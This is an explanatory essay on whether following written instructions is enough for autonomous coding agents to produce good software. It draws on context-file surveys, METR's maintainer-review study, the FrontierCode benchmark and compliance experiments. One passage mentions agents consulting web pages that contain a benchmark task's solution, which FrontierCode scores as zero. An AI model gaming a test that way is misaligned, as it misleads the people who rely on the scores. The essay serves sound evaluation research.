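# Whether Following Instructions Is Enough for Quality in Autonomous Coding Agents

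## What the question asks

A coding agent is a language model that reads and edits a codebase (the files that make up a program) and runs commands, repeating these steps until it judges the task done. Developers give it written instructions, some for a single task and others kept in the project for every task. Much of the agent's work now happens with nobody watching. The question is whether following instructions is enough for the agent to produce good software. If it is, developers should put their effort into writing better instructions, but if it isn't, they also need something else, such as a reviewer or an automatic check.

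### From task to pull request

A coding agent starts with a task in ordinary language, such as "customers can't reset their passwords on the mobile site, fix it". The software around the model gives it this text and a context file, such as AGENTS.md or CLAUDE.md, which holds the project's standing instructions. *Do They Do as They Are Told?* (Voria, Kashiwa and colleagues, 2026) compares context files to the README files that programmers have long written for one another, and notes that tools like Claude Code, OpenAI Codex and GitHub Copilot load them automatically when a session starts. Each tool began with its own file name, but AGENTS.md is becoming a shared format, according to *Does the Agent's Map Match the Territory?* (2026).

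The model then issues a command, such as a search of the codebase for the word "password". The surrounding software runs the command and adds the output to the text the model reads. The model opens a file, proposes an edit and runs the project's tests, which are small programs that call the code with known inputs and compare the output with the right answer. If a test fails, the error message is added to the text and the model tries another edit. This can go on for hundreds of steps, until the model stops issuing commands and reports that it has finished. Apart from any existing tests, nothing in the loop checks whether that report is right. An autonomous run is one in which no human corrects the agent between the task and the result.

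In a shared project, the result usually arrives as a pull request, a set of proposed changes submitted for review. A maintainer, who is responsible for the codebase, reads the changes and decides whether to merge them into it. After an autonomous run, the pull request may be the first part of the work that a person sees.

The useful length of such a run has grown quickly. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, measures a model's ability in human working time. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) defines METR's "50% time horizon" as the time people need for the software tasks that an AI solves with 50% probability. On METR's original plot, the length of the tasks that leading models could complete doubled every four months, according to *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026), which relays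 a report in MIT Technology Review. An update in November 2026 added tasks that would take people far longer, and *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues at METR, 2026) describes the models' abilities as improving fast and getting harder to measure. The rate of growth is more certain than the length of any one model's horizon. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026), a reanalysis of METR's data, found that a plausible systematic error in the human times would shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction but hardly change the rate of growth.

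A larger limitation for this question is that the steady gains are on tasks where a program can check success. Models did worse when METR gave them tasks that require judgement. One task was to design new evaluations for METR's researchers, who found none of them useful, Newsroom America reported. The research group Epoch AI tried six models, including the top two on its capability index, on work from its own office. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reports that none met the standard Epoch sets for employees. These results make it hard to treat a long time horizon as a sign that the work is good, though neither exercise tested code quality.

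### Working, obeying and being good

Whether code works, whether it follows its instructions, and whether it is good are separate questions that are easy to confuse. A small hypothetical example shows how they differ.

A lending library tracks its loans with a small program. Its developer gives an agent the task "Add a function that returns the date a book is due back, three weeks after the loan." A function is a named piece of code that the rest of the program can call. The context file has two rules: write function names in lower case with underscores between words, and add no outside packages, meaning code that other people publish and maintain.

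Suppose the agent writes a function that returns the right date but names it `dueDate`, which breaks a naming rule. No borrower will notice, though the next programmer may when a search for `due_date` finds nothing.

Or say the context file has one more line, "read dates in the loans table as month first", which someone wrote before the library switched its records to day first. An agent that obeys this line reads a loan date of 4 March as 3 April, so the function returns a date a month too late. The agent followed every instruction, but the code doesn't work. Out-of-date context files are common enough that the problem has a name, "context rot", which *Does the Agent's Map Match the Territory?* credits to the researchers Treude and Baltes.

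Suppose the stale line is gone and the agent writes `due_date`. It returns correct dates and uses no outside packages, but it takes sixty lines to work out leap years and month lengths by hand. The codebase already had a function, `add_days`, that does this, and the rest of the program uses it. The new code works and follows the instructions, but it is poor because it lacks maintainability, the ease and safety with which people can later understand and change it. Somebody has to read the sixty lines. If the library later decides that no book may be due on a day it is closed, a programmer will change `add_days` and quite possibly miss the separate calculation in `due_date`.

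An agent can also do good work while disobeying an instruction. The instruction here was to add a function, but if the codebase already contained a function `return_deadline` that gives exactly this date, the best response would be to add nothing and point that out. Most maintainers would be happier with that than with a duplicate function.

Researchers measure code quality by running tests, recording maintainers' verdicts, computing static measures (properties such as length and complexity that a program can calculate without running the code), and tracking how hard the code is to change later, for example by the share of later edits that repair earlier ones. Code can do well on one of these measures and badly on another. *How Do Developers Maintain and Evolve Their Agents' Instructions?* (Voria, Cannavale and colleagues, 2026) cites studies in which code that passed all its tests still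 had hidden bugs and security holes. *An Empirical Study of Maintainer-Identified AI Slop Pull Requests* (Vanderose, 2026) found that maintainers' reasons for rejecting AI-written pull requests ranged from a failed build to "looks AI to me".

### The words and the intent

"Following an instruction" can mean doing what the words say, in the narrow sense, or doing what the person who wrote them wanted, in the broad sense. The agent that found `return_deadline` and added nothing followed its instruction only in the broad sense.

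The gap between the two can be wide even for a short request. In *The gap between a Helpful Assistant and a Senior Engineer*, the programmer ezyang imagines asking an agent to build a command-line calculator. If the calculator is a toy, a short script is right, and an agent that also built a test suite, crash reporting and usage tracking would baffle its user. If the user plans to release the calculator to the public, leaving out the tests would be negligent. The request is the same in both cases, but the situation is different. ezyang considers reading the situation a large part of a senior engineer's job, whereas a helpful assistant's first duty is to the user's instructions.

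The broad sense is probably the one that matters in daily work, but it is nearly useless as something to test. People who ask for software almost always want good software. If following instructions means satisfying that want, then an agent that delivers bad code has not followed its instructions, whatever they said, and the claim that following instructions is enough for quality becomes true by definition. The narrow sense is the one to test because it leaves open whether carrying out the written instructions leads to good work. "Instruction-following" without further comment therefore means doing what the written instructions say.

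One objection is that nobody can read an instruction without guessing at its purpose. "Add a function" doesn't specify a programming language, and an agent that used one foreign to the project would be perverse rather than literal. The line between words and intent is therefore blurry, but it can be drawn in practice by asking whether a competent stranger, with only the written instructions and the codebase, could tell if the result complies. The stranger would reject a function in the wrong language, but would have no grounds to demand crash reporting in a calculator.

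### Checkable rules and judgement criteria

Some instructions are checkable rules, meaning that a program can decide whether the agent followed them. The library's naming rule is one, because a script can list the functions and compare each name with a pattern. The ban on outside packages is another, because a script can compare the project's list of packages before and after the change. Other instructions are judgement criteria, such as "keep the design simple" or "name things after what they are for". Deciding whether code meets these takes judgement, and two experienced programmers can read the same code and disagree.

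Voria, Kashiwa and colleagues had to draw this line to study real context files. They kept the instructions that were explicit (the file states them directly), actionable (they prescribe some concrete behaviour) and observable (the changed files show whether the agent complied). A language model then wrote measuring scripts for each instruction. The researchers accepted a script only if it passed a minimum number of trial cases and at least one independently generated script corroborated it. They dropped any instruction that no script could measure, and they warn that some instructions look observable in the abstract but turn out to be impossible to measure. The procedure is careful, but the resulting compliance rates describe checkable rules and provide little information about instructions like "keep the design simple", which covers much of what was wrong with the sixty-line function.

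The border between the two kinds can move. *What is the quality of software that AI writes?* points out that programmers broadly agree on avoiding very large functions, duplicated code and needlessly deep chains of calls. Programs can compute some measures of complexity, so a team can turn "avoid very large functions" into "no function longer than fifty lines". A script can enforce the new rule, but it loses some of the original meaning. An agent can satisfy it by cutting an eighty-line function in the middle, which makes the code harder to follow because the two halves make sense only when read together.

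### The argument and what would refute it

With these terms, the case for relying on instructions alone looks like this:

1. People can write down beforehand everything that makes the work good.
2. The agent does what they have written.
3. It goes on doing so as its own earlier work accumulates.

Therefore good instructions are enough for an agent working alone.

The conclusion follows if all three premises hold, so the dispute is about the premises.

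Somebody could make premise 1 trivially true by writing "produce work that a careful maintainer would be happy to merge" and declaring the instructions complete. That moves the difficulty into premise 2, because the entire question is then whether the agent can carry out that sentence. The more specific the instructions are, the more the argument depends on the writer's foresight rather than the agent's judgement. Premise 1 is worth testing only for instructions specific enough that the competent stranger could apply them.

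Instructions need to cover only what the agent would otherwise get wrong, because agents do many things well without being told. For example, the code that *What is the quality of software that AI writes?* criticizes at length still avoids absurd variable names, even though hardly anyone writes a rule against them. However, the person writing the instructions has to know in advance what the agent will get wrong.

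Premise 1 would be refuted if maintainers kept finding new reasons to reject compliant code however long the context file got, or if they couldn't state their reasons in a way anyone else could apply. Reasons that depend on facts nobody had beforehand would also count, as when an agent discovers halfway through that two parts of a program store the same customer differently and somebody has to choose between them. A single rejected pull request would not be enough, even if its code complied with every rule, because the maintainer can add the missing rule to the context file for the next run.

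What people happen to write is weaker evidence. Voria, Kashiwa and colleagues cite a survey by Chatlatanagulchai and colleagues of about 2,300 context files, which found implementation details in 69.9% of them and build and run commands in 62.3%, but security and performance in only 14.5% each. This shows that developers leave out things they care about, but not that they couldn't have included them. ezyang considers the optimistic view that a smart model will infer the rest if enough is written about a project's surroundings, but objects to the effort of repeating the exercise for every new project. The alternative ezyang describes is an agent that gathers its own context, but such an agent may have to talk to people, and then it is no longer clear that it is working alone.

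Premise 2 fails if agents leave clear instructions undone when nothing prevented them from complying. Voria, Kashiwa and colleagues call the premise an "untested assumption" behind the use of context files. The compliance rate matters a great deal because small lapses compound. If a file has twenty rules and an agent follows each of them 95% of the time, independently of the others, it follows all twenty in only about 36% of tasks (0.95^20). Real lapses may not be independent, and an average compliance rate can't distinguish an agent that always ignores the same rule from one that breaks rules at random, though the two problems have different remedies.

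Premise 3 is about time, and it can fail in two ways that need different experiments. Within one session, the context grows and the instructions become a smaller and more distant part of it. *Does the Agent's Map Match the Territory?* cites a study by McMillan in which adherence dropped as a session went on. Across sessions, the context file loads afresh, but more and more of the codebase is the agent's own earlier code, and the agent follows the patterns it finds there, including any faults. To test for the first effect, one would give the same rule early and late in a session. To test for the second, one would give the same task on a clean codebase and on one that an agent had built. If compliance or quality fell in either comparison with the instructions unchanged, that would be evidence against premise 3. Quality can also fall when every single change complies, as when a function grows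 by five harmless lines at a time until forty such additions have made it bad. This could count as a failure of premise 1, since nobody wrote a rule about the total, but it only shows up over a long run.

If a premise is false, the argument fails, but agents could still work alone because a team can add other ways of getting good work besides instructions. If an agent often forgets the naming rule, for example, a script can reject each change that breaks it and return the error message. The agent will then fix the name in the same loop it uses to fix failing tests. Instructions would not be enough for that project, but the agent would still work without human intervention.

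How much a check helps depends on which premise fails. Checks work well when the agent breaks a checkable rule, early or late in a run, because a program can already apply the rule. They help much less when premise 1 fails, because no one can program a check for a quality that no one has described. The team then needs a judge who can recognise poor work without a rule. The judge could be a person, in which case the agent no longer works alone, or another model, in which case someone has to test whether its judgments are good.

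## What reviewers want that the instructions leave out

The first premise is that people can write down beforehand everything that makes the work good. Researchers can easily sort and count what people write down now, because many context files are in public repositories.

### What developers put in context files

Chatlatanagulchai, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Agent READMEs*, collected 2,303 context files from 1,925 repositories and sorted a random sample of 332 by topic. This is the survey that Voria, Kashiwa and colleagues cite. Besides the implementation details and build commands already mentioned, 75.9% of the sampled files explained how to run the tests and 68.1% described the architecture (how the parts of the system fit together). Security and performance each appeared in only about one file in seven.

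The percentages overstate how thoroughly the files cover each topic, since a file with one line about security counts the same as one with a page on it. Most of the files are too short to include a page on security. The median length was 535 words for GitHub Copilot, 485 for Claude Code and about 336 for OpenAI Codex.

However, 44.6% of the files had guidance on maintenance, and some of it is what a reviewer would want. The developers of LangChain, a library for building applications on language models, tell agents not to change the names or order of arguments in public functions, and show a bad example next to a good one. Other people's programs call those functions, so renaming an argument can break code that the agent never sees.

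In *Rule Taxonomy and Evolution in AI IDEs*, Cai, Li and colleagues (2026) asked whether developers write the most rules about the topics they value most. They split 325 rule files from 83 open-source projects into 7,310 rules, sorted them into 25 categories, and had 99 practitioners rate each category's importance from 1 to 5. System architecture got the highest average rating, 4.25, but only 2.67% of the rules were about it. Workflow conventions, such as running the tests before committing a change, had the most rules (9.29%) but a rating in the bottom quarter.

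This mismatch is weaker than it sounds. All 25 average ratings fell between 3.61 and 4.25, and no category was a statistically significant outlier when Cai and colleagues plotted ratings against rule counts. The number of rules is also a poor measure of attention. One sentence can settle which part of a system may access the database, while naming conventions can take thirty lines. This probably helps explain why architecture appears in most files in one study but in few rules in the other. Most of the projects were also small. About 60% had fewer than 50 commits (saved sets of changes), and half had a single contributor, who may have seen no need to describe a design that nobody else worked on.

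Practitioners report that they often write rules in response to the AI's mistakes. Of the 99, 48 add a rule only when the AI makes a mistake, and 71 have an AI draft the rules and then refine them (they could choose more than one answer). When asked what prompts them to change existing files, 77.78% chose correcting the AI's errors. In the projects' histories, only 6.35% of the 504 changes with a clear reason were corrections of this kind, but some corrections may not be identifiable. For example, if a developer adds "use the shared date functions" after a bad pull request, the change doesn't show what prompted it.

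These answers matter because the premise includes the word "beforehand". A rule added after a mistake can't prevent that mistake from happening the first time, and in an autonomous run nobody sees it until the work is finished.

### Patches that pass the tests and fail review

Counting topics doesn't show which omissions do harm. Finding that out requires showing maintainers agents' work and asking why they would reject it. METR did this in March 2026, and *Introducing FrontierCode* (Lu, Pan and colleagues, 2026) cites METR's experiments of this kind among its reasons for building a stricter test. The newest model METR included, Claude Sonnet 4.5, is now more than a year old, so the numbers are not a guide to current agents.

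METR started from SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of 500 real issues (bug reports and requests) from open-source projects. The agent gets the issue and the codebase and writes a patch (a set of edits), which passes if hidden tests succeed. Four active maintainers of three of the projects, scikit-learn, Sphinx and pytest, reviewed 296 pull requests by five models without knowing whether a person or a model had written each one. They either accepted the pull request or requested changes and gave the main reason for requesting them.

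Maintainers can be inconsistent, so METR also had them review 47 human-written patches that the projects had already merged. They accepted only 68% of these. METR divided each model's merge rate by that figure, so a model with 34% of its patches accepted gets an adjusted rate of 50%. Even after this adjustment, merge rates averaged about 24 percentage points below test pass rates, with a standard error of 2.7 points. Maintainers would have rejected roughly half of the patches that passed the tests.

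Missing instructions explain only part of that gap. METR sorted the rejections into failures of core functionality (the patch didn't resolve the issue, or it had bugs that the tests missed), damage to other code, and poor code quality, such as verbose code or code that ignored the project's standards. An agent that leaves the bug in place has failed to do something the issue asked for. The rejections relevant to premise 1 are mainly those for code quality.

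Those rejections varied by model. Claude Opus 4's merge rate was about the same as Claude 3.7 Sonnet's, but many patches that would earlier have failed the tests now failed only on code quality. Claude Sonnet 4.5 then improved mostly on code quality, where GPT-5 was substantially weaker than Anthropic's models. Every model worked on the same issues, so these differences probably come from the models rather than from better instructions.

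METR cautioned that the agents had one attempt each, whereas a human contributor would normally get comments from the maintainer and revise. It did not claim that the agents were incapable of passing review, and it thought better prompts and more work on the set-up would probably fix many of the quality problems. If that is right, the study supports premise 1, because somebody could have written down the missing standards. Testing this would require giving the agents the maintainers' objections as instructions and running them again.

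The 68% approval rate for human patches raises a different problem for the premise, because it means maintainers rejected about a third of the patches that their own projects had accepted. The set-up explains some of this, as the issues were old and the reviewers worked without the automatic checks they normally rely on. The disagreement was mostly about finishing touches, since the maintainers rated about 85% of the human patches as at least 80% of the way to being mergeable. But the patches changed only about 17 lines on average, and experienced people still differed over whether they were ready. Even if a context file fully satisfied one maintainer, another could still have reasons to send the agent's work back.

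### How FrontierCode grades a patch

In June 2026, Lu and colleagues at Cognition released FrontierCode, a benchmark that grades patches on whether a maintainer would merge them. Cognition sells a coding agent called Devin, so it has a commercial interest in how people measure coding agents. Outsiders can't inspect most of the criteria because Cognition keeps the tasks private to prevent them from leaking into training data.

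For each task, a maintainer chooses a realistic piece of work from their repository. The agent gets a short description, about a third as long as those in the older benchmark SWE-Bench Pro, and the project's general guidelines on testing, formatting and style, like those in an AGENTS.md file. It works alone and submits a patch, which is graded against a list of criteria the maintainer wrote for that task.

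Some criteria are ordinary tests of whether the code works. Agents may choose different names for the same function, so a language model can adapt these tests to the patch to keep a good solution from failing over a name. Other criteria concern the tests the agent wrote. The grading program runs them on the original code, where they should fail, because a test that passes while the bug is still there doesn't detect the bug. Scope checks limit which files the patch may touch and how many lines it may change, and a language model can judge whether the edits stay within, say, one function. For design and readability, a language model grades the patch against a written question.

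The maintainer labels each criterion a blocker or a non-blocker. Failing a blocker would stop the merge, usually because the patch behaves incorrectly but sometimes because it performs poorly or makes edits outside the permitted scope. Non-blockers cover issues, such as style and readability, that a reviewer might mention but let through. A patch that fails any blocker scores zero; otherwise it passes, and its score is the weighted share of the criteria it meets.

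A model's score is therefore different from its pass rate. The two are related as follows:

average score = pass rate × average score of the patches that pass

Suppose an agent makes ten attempts. Four fail a blocker and score zero, and the other six each earn 80% of the points. The agent's pass rate is 60%, but its score is 48%, which understates the share of patches maintainers would merge. The score can't be higher than the pass rate, because a passing patch can lose points on non-blockers but can't earn more than 100%.

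In the first version, Claude Opus 4.8 did best, with 51.8% on all 150 tasks, 34.3% on the hardest 100 and 13.4% on the hardest 50. GPT-5.5 scored 6.3% on the hardest 50. Under a rule added in version 1.1, described in Epoch AI's *FrontierCode 1.1*, a run also gets zero if the agent used the internet unfairly, for example by consulting a page that contains the solution.

Version 2.0 followed on 27 October 2026. According to Cognition's *FrontierCode 2.0* (2026), it has 43% more blocking criteria than version 1.1, draws on 55% more repositories, and needs larger changes, with 89% more lines in the average reference solution (the example answer for a task). Scores fell by very different amounts. Claude Opus 5.5 went from 54.6% to 45.5%, while Kimi K3 went from 44.2% to 17.7%. The eight models Cognition compared were within 11 points of each other on version 1.1 and spread over 28 points on version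 2.0.

The latest leader is Claude Fable 5.2, which Anthropic released on 9 November. *Anthropic releases Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2* (Franzen, 2026) reports that it scored 49.1%, against 42.8% for GPT-6 Astra and 41.1% for Google's Gemini 4 Carbon. Fable ran at its second-highest effort setting and Carbon at a medium one, so the gap between them is hard to interpret. At its highest setting, Fable cost $44.70 per task and did slightly worse than at the setting below, so extra computation no longer helped. Since the score is a lower limit on the pass rate, Fable cleared every blocker in at least 49.1% of its attempts.

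Much of version 2.0 measures whether agents meet requirements that the instructions leave out. Cognition says that models have become very good at following long, careful specifications but struggle with unstated constraints, such as reusing existing code, keeping to a repository's conventions and writing tests that would catch real bugs. Another group of criteria, called "thoroughness", covers things the agent should work out from the codebase. For example, if the description mentions a bug in one place and the same bug exists in neighbouring code, the agent should fix both. The scores may have spread out because such criteria now carry more weight, but the tasks also got bigger, and the published totals don't separate the two effects.

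### A warning message in two pieces

Lu and colleagues published one task in full, and it shows how small an omission can be. It comes from jsonschema, a C++ program that prints warnings in many places. The maintainer wanted the agent to route all of them through one new function, `LOG_WARNING()`. The function had to print to standard error (the output channel that programs use for problems), do so whether or not the user had asked for detailed output, and add the prefix "warning:" automatically.

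Some of the warnings run over several lines. For these, Claude Opus 4.8 consistently wrote code of this form, here in shortened form:

```cpp
LOG_WARNING() << "First line of the warning\n";
std::cerr     << "Second line\n";
```

The maintainer's criteria required this instead:

```cpp
LOG_WARNING() << "First line of the warning\n"
              << "Second line\n";
```

In C++, `std::cerr` writes to standard error. `LOG_WARNING()` prints the prefix and returns an output stream, which is currently also standard error. Both versions therefore print the same text to the same place. A user would see no difference, and a test that compares the program's output with the expected output would give the same result for both.

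The two versions behave differently if the maintainers later change `LOG_WARNING()` to send warnings to a log file. With the second version, that one edit moves every warning. With the first, the opening line of each long warning goes to the file and the rest stays on the user's screen, without a prefix or explanation. The patch relies on the two channels being the same in each of these places, although the single function was meant to keep the rest of the code from depending on where warnings go. The maintainer made this criterion a blocker, so a patch that fails it scores zero however good the rest is.

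In an autonomous run, the maintainer's comment comes only after the agent has finished. That is a reason to give a zero, even though it may seem harsh when, in ordinary review, the maintainer would leave a one-line comment and the agent would fix the problem within minutes.

It is unclear whether the agent broke the instruction or the instruction had a gap. The task was to use the new function "in every instance" of a warning message. The agent replaced every place where the old code printed "warning:", which complies if each of those places counts as an instance, but it used the function only for the first line, which doesn't comply if the message is the whole text. The description also began by asking the agent to "encapsulate" the warnings, which in programming means hiding a detail behind a single interface. The leftover uses of `std::cerr` expose that detail, so there is a reasonable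 case that the agent broke the instruction.

The case for a gap is somewhat better, at least for instruction-following in the narrow sense. The patch meets all three listed requirements. On the rest, a competent stranger with only the instructions and the codebase could defend either verdict. Knowing the function's purpose would settle the matter, but the description omits that the destination of warnings might change.

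The instructions could have covered this with one more sentence, such as "send every line of a warning through `LOG_WARNING()`". The maintainer did write a similar requirement, but put it in the grading criteria. It is hard to know in advance that the agent will need that sentence, because somebody who thinks of a warning as one thing may never imagine that an agent would split it in two. Lu and colleagues, who built the benchmark, call the way models fail this task "somewhat surprising".

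### Knowledge that stays in people's heads

One general argument against premise 1 is that part of what makes code good is tacit, meaning that the people who know it have never put it into words and might not be able to if asked. The LOG_WARNING task is a mild case of this. *Does the Agent's Map Match the Territory?* cites the computer scientist Peter Naur for the view that much of the knowledge of how a system is built lives in developers' heads. Human newcomers pick it up over weeks by reading the code and talking to colleagues, but an agent starts each session with no memory of the project.

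Design intent is one part of this knowledge. The maintainer of jsonschema knew what `LOG_WARNING()` was for, and that knowledge, more than any rule about multi-line messages, makes the split version look wrong. Expectations about the future are another part. In the library example, a developer who has dealt with the librarians for years has a fair idea of which changes to due dates are coming. Reviewers may also know about hidden connections between files. Suppose the library has a script that sends reminder emails and finds the due date by looking for the word "Due" on the printed loan slip. Nothing in the code for the slip mentions the script. If an agent changes "Due" to "Return by", the edit looks harmless from that file alone, but the reminders stop.

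*Does the Agent's Map Match the Territory?* cites a survey of popular repositories in which 74% of the directives to agents came without a reason, and another study that found context files rarely explain how the system is expected to evolve. Even a short reason helps, because a reader can apply it to cases the writer didn't foresee. If the task description had added "so that we can redirect warnings later", an agent could have worked out for itself what to do with long messages.

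Even the rules developers write down can depend on knowledge they leave out. *Does the Agent's Map Match the Territory?* also checked 184 rules about which parts of a system may use which other parts, and found that the code already broke 33 of them (18%) when they were written. Older code was usually the cause, and nearly all of those rules stayed broken. The rules often described the architecture the team wanted, while the code still had the one the team was trying to replace. The developers presumably know which old files are exceptions that nobody should copy, but an agent sees a rule and a codebase that contradict each other, with no indication of which to follow.

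None of this proves that the knowledge can't be written down. Developers may leave reasons out because they are busy, or because they never needed to write them down when all their colleagues were people who could ask. The LangChain rule about argument names is a counterexample to the strongest form of the argument, since it deals with future changes and code outside the repository in a few lines.

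### What forty hours per task buys

FrontierCode is the best reply to the argument from tacit knowledge, because its maintainers did write their standards down. More than 20 maintainers each spent over 40 hours per task. They recorded the rationale for every criterion. They tried to cheat their own criteria with deliberately wrong or incomplete solutions, then wrote a valid but unusual solution to check that the criteria accepted it. They also had to produce four solutions of differing quality and check that the scores ranked them correctly. An experienced contributor and a Cognition researcher reviewed the result and often sent it back.

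Many of the resulting criteria are about taste, such as whether code is idiomatic or easy to read, and a language model applies them by reading the maintainer's words. The maintainers could state their reasons clearly enough for a model to do the marking, which counts in favour of premise 1.

It is less clear that the lists are complete. Lu and colleagues say that a maintainer would approve any pull request that meets the criteria. Their main evidence is a rate of false positives (bad patches that pass) 81% lower than that of SWE-Bench Pro. That is a large improvement on an older benchmark, but it doesn't show how many bad patches still pass. Version 2.0 gives some reason for caution. When Cognition audited the reference solutions taken from the projects' merged code, people and models frequently found subtle problems, including a security hole that Cognition then reported to the project.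 In 80% of the tasks, the final reference solution differs from what the project had merged. Specialists kept finding more to ask for in solutions that had already been accepted, so they seem to have been discovering a standard as they studied the code rather than writing down one they already had.

Developers have to write instructions before the code exists. The FrontierCode maintainers already had a known solution when they wrote their criteria, and they could revise those criteria after seeing how various attempts went wrong. A developer who briefs an agent on new work has no known solution or earlier attempts to draw on.

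At 40 hours each, 150 tasks take 6,000 hours, or about three years of full-time expert work. Not all of that time counts against premise 1, because much of it went into tests, trial solutions and defences against cheating, which a benchmark needs but a briefing doesn't. Someone who only wanted to tell an agent what to watch out for could finish much sooner. But for a change like the LOG_WARNING one, even a tenth of the time, four hours, is probably longer than a maintainer would need to make the change by hand, which leaves little reason to use an agent.

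The effort of writing down a standard is easier to justify when it applies to many tasks. A team writes "reuse the shared date functions" once and benefits in every later session, if agents comply. A program can also enforce some of these rules. But much of what the FrontierCode maintainers wrote can't be reused this way. The requirement about multi-line warnings concerns a function that didn't exist until the task created it, and the next task will have some other detail of that kind. So premise 1 is plausible for a project's recurring conventions, which people can collect over time. For the design decisions inside a particular task, it holds only if somebody does more work than most people would consider before an ordinary change.

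One test would be to give agents the maintainers' criteria along with the task and see how much their scores rise. Cognition says that models handle careful specifications very well, which suggests the scores would rise a lot. If they did, the written standards would be good enough for those tasks, and the remaining objection to premise 1 would be the work of writing them.

Better models could reduce that labour, because people would have less to spell out. Claude Fable 5.2 clears all the blockers in about half of its attempts or more when given a short description and some general guidelines. It can't have read the criteria, so it must be inferring many of them from the codebase and from what it learned in training. Further progress would make it easier to let agents work unsupervised from brief instructions. But it would give less support to the claim that following instructions is enough,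 because more of the quality would come from the model's own judgement about things nobody told it to do.

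## Whether agents follow the quality rules they are given

The second premise is that the agent follows the instructions people have written. Researchers have tested this premise on context files from real projects, in controlled experiments with a single rule, and on benchmarks that give the agent many rules at once.

### Rules that agents always follow or never follow

*Do They Do as They Are Told?* provides the closest evidence from everyday work. Voria and colleagues matched 621 versions of context files from 268 public repositories with 6,541 commits that agents made while those versions were in effect. The files contained 14,902 candidate instructions, but the researchers could measure compliance with only about one in seven.

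| Condition, added to those above it | Instructions left |
|---|---|
| Candidate instruction found in a file | 14,902 |
| The file states it explicitly | 10,324 |
| It prescribes a concrete action | 8,726 |
| The changed files would show compliance | 6,552 |
| A measuring script passed the acceptance tests | 4,123 |
| At least one commit touched a relevant type of file | 2,053 |

The instructions that dropped out differ from those that remained. "Run the linter" (a program that checks code style) is clear, but the changed files don't show whether the agent ran it. Fewer than half of the observable security instructions got a working script. About half of the 2,053 remaining instructions were implementation details, meaning conventions for the code itself.

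Agents followed 54.4% of these instructions in every commit where they applied and 37.3% in none. Only 8.3% fell in between, so hardly any instruction had a compliance rate near the mean of 59.8%. This suggests that agents mostly ignore the same rules repeatedly rather than breaking rules at random. That would make the problem easier to fix, because a team could find the ignored rules and deal with each one. But the team would learn little about the other rules by spot-checking a few.

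Compliance averaged 63.6% for implementation details, 49.2% for testing, 38.2% for architecture and 34.0% for development process, such as commit messages and branches. The architecture figure is weak evidence of a maintainability problem because it rests on 40 instructions, and no difference between architecture and another category remained significant after correction for multiple comparisons. When Voria and colleagues required at least three applicable commits per instruction, the gap for development process remained but was no longer statistically significant. Only 14 development process instructions met that requirement, and their average compliance was even lower, at 25.0%. Only the gap between implementation details and testing stayed significant in every check.

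Compliance also differed between agents. GitHub Copilot averaged 66.0%, compared with 52.2% for Claude Code and 51.2% for OpenAI Codex. The gap between Copilot and Claude Code was robust, but the agents worked in different projects under different rules, so it may not reflect how well they follow rules.

### How far to trust the compliance rates

Voria and colleagues read 94 of the accepted scripts and found that only 67 (71.3%) measured what the instruction required. The most common fault was to treat an example as the rule. Suppose the library's context file contained the rule "use lower case with underscores, as in `due_date`". A faulty script might require every commit to contain a function called `due_date`, and so record a violation for nearly every commit. Errors like this make agents appear to follow instructions less often than they do.

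Other errors make agents appear to follow the rules more often than they do. Some 62.3% of the accepted scripts report compliance when they find nothing relevant to check. The researchers tried to avoid such cases by running a script only on commits that touched the right type of file, but this filter is coarse. A rule about database code could count as applicable to any commit that changed a Python file, and a commit unrelated to the database would then count as compliant.

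Nobody knows which kind of error is larger, but both exaggerate the split between "always" and "never". A script with an impossible demand gives 0% whatever the agent does, and one that passes everything gives 100%. Small samples also exaggerate the split. The median instruction applied to three commits, and 540 instructions applied to just one, so their rates could only be 0% or 100%. Of the 819 instructions that applied to at least five commits, 86.2% were still at 0% or 100%, so small samples probably don't explain most of the split. This doesn't rule out faulty scripts, which would make the same error on every commit.

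Agents can also score 0% on a rule they mostly follow, because each script gives one verdict for an entire commit. If an agent names nine functions correctly and one incorrectly, the naming rule counts as broken. The scripts also check all the code in each changed file, including existing code. Since 18% of the dependency rules in *Does the Agent's Map Match the Territory?* were already broken when developers wrote them, some of the violations may predate the agent's work.

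In *Does the Agent's Map Match the Territory?*, Ghimire and Damian looked for new breaches of dependency rules in 7,480 commits, and found them in 0.29% of the commits made with an agent's help and 0.16% of the others. There were only 14 breaches, so the difference could easily be chance. These low rates don't contradict the much less favourable result from Voria and colleagues, because most commits give no reason to break a dependency rule. For example, a change to the web page that doesn't need the database will comply with the rule "the web page must not import the database code" whether or not the agent has read it.

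Neither study shows that the context file caused the compliance. An agent may follow a naming convention because most programmers in that language do. Cai and colleagues provide somewhat better evidence. According to Ghimire and Damian's summary, they checked 160 rule updates and found that the affected code followed the rules more often after an update than before. But a developer who has just changed a rule may also watch the agent more closely, which could also explain the improvement.

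### One comment in thousands of functions

*Instruction Adherence in Coding Agent Configuration Files* (McMillan, May 2026) avoided most of these problems by testing a rule that no agent would follow by accident. The context file told Claude Code to begin the body of every new or modified function with the comment `// @tracked`, supposedly for an internal audit system. A program checked each function for the comment. Without a context file, agents wrote it in none of 1,669 functions. With one, the main model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, usually wrote it in about two-thirds of functions.

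The experiment covered 1,650 sessions, two codebases and 16,050 functions. McMillan varied four features of the set-up:

- the length of the file, from 25 to 500 lines
- the position of the rule, from the top of the file to the bottom
- the number of context files
- whether a second file contradicted the rule by forbidding such comments inside functions

File length, position, contradiction and the number of files had no detectable effect on compliance. Compliance was 60.0% with a 25-line file and 64.0% with a 500-line one. A Bayesian analysis favoured "no effect" by roughly ten to one for length and twenty to one for contradiction. The evidence on position and the number of files is weaker, and effects smaller than about six percentage points remain possible.

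The task affected compliance far more. Agents complied in 84.4% of functions when building a button, 71.3% when building an analytics page and 45.1% when reorganising an existing sidebar. The sidebar was the only task that mainly involved changing old code, but McMillan warns against concluding that agents forget rules when they edit rather than write, because the tasks differed in many other ways.

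Compliance also fell within a session. On average, the odds that a function included the comment fell by 5.6% with each further function the agent wrote. If the decline were steady, an agent at 80% compliance (odds of 4 to 1) would drop to about 63% (odds of 1.7 to 1) after fifteen more functions.

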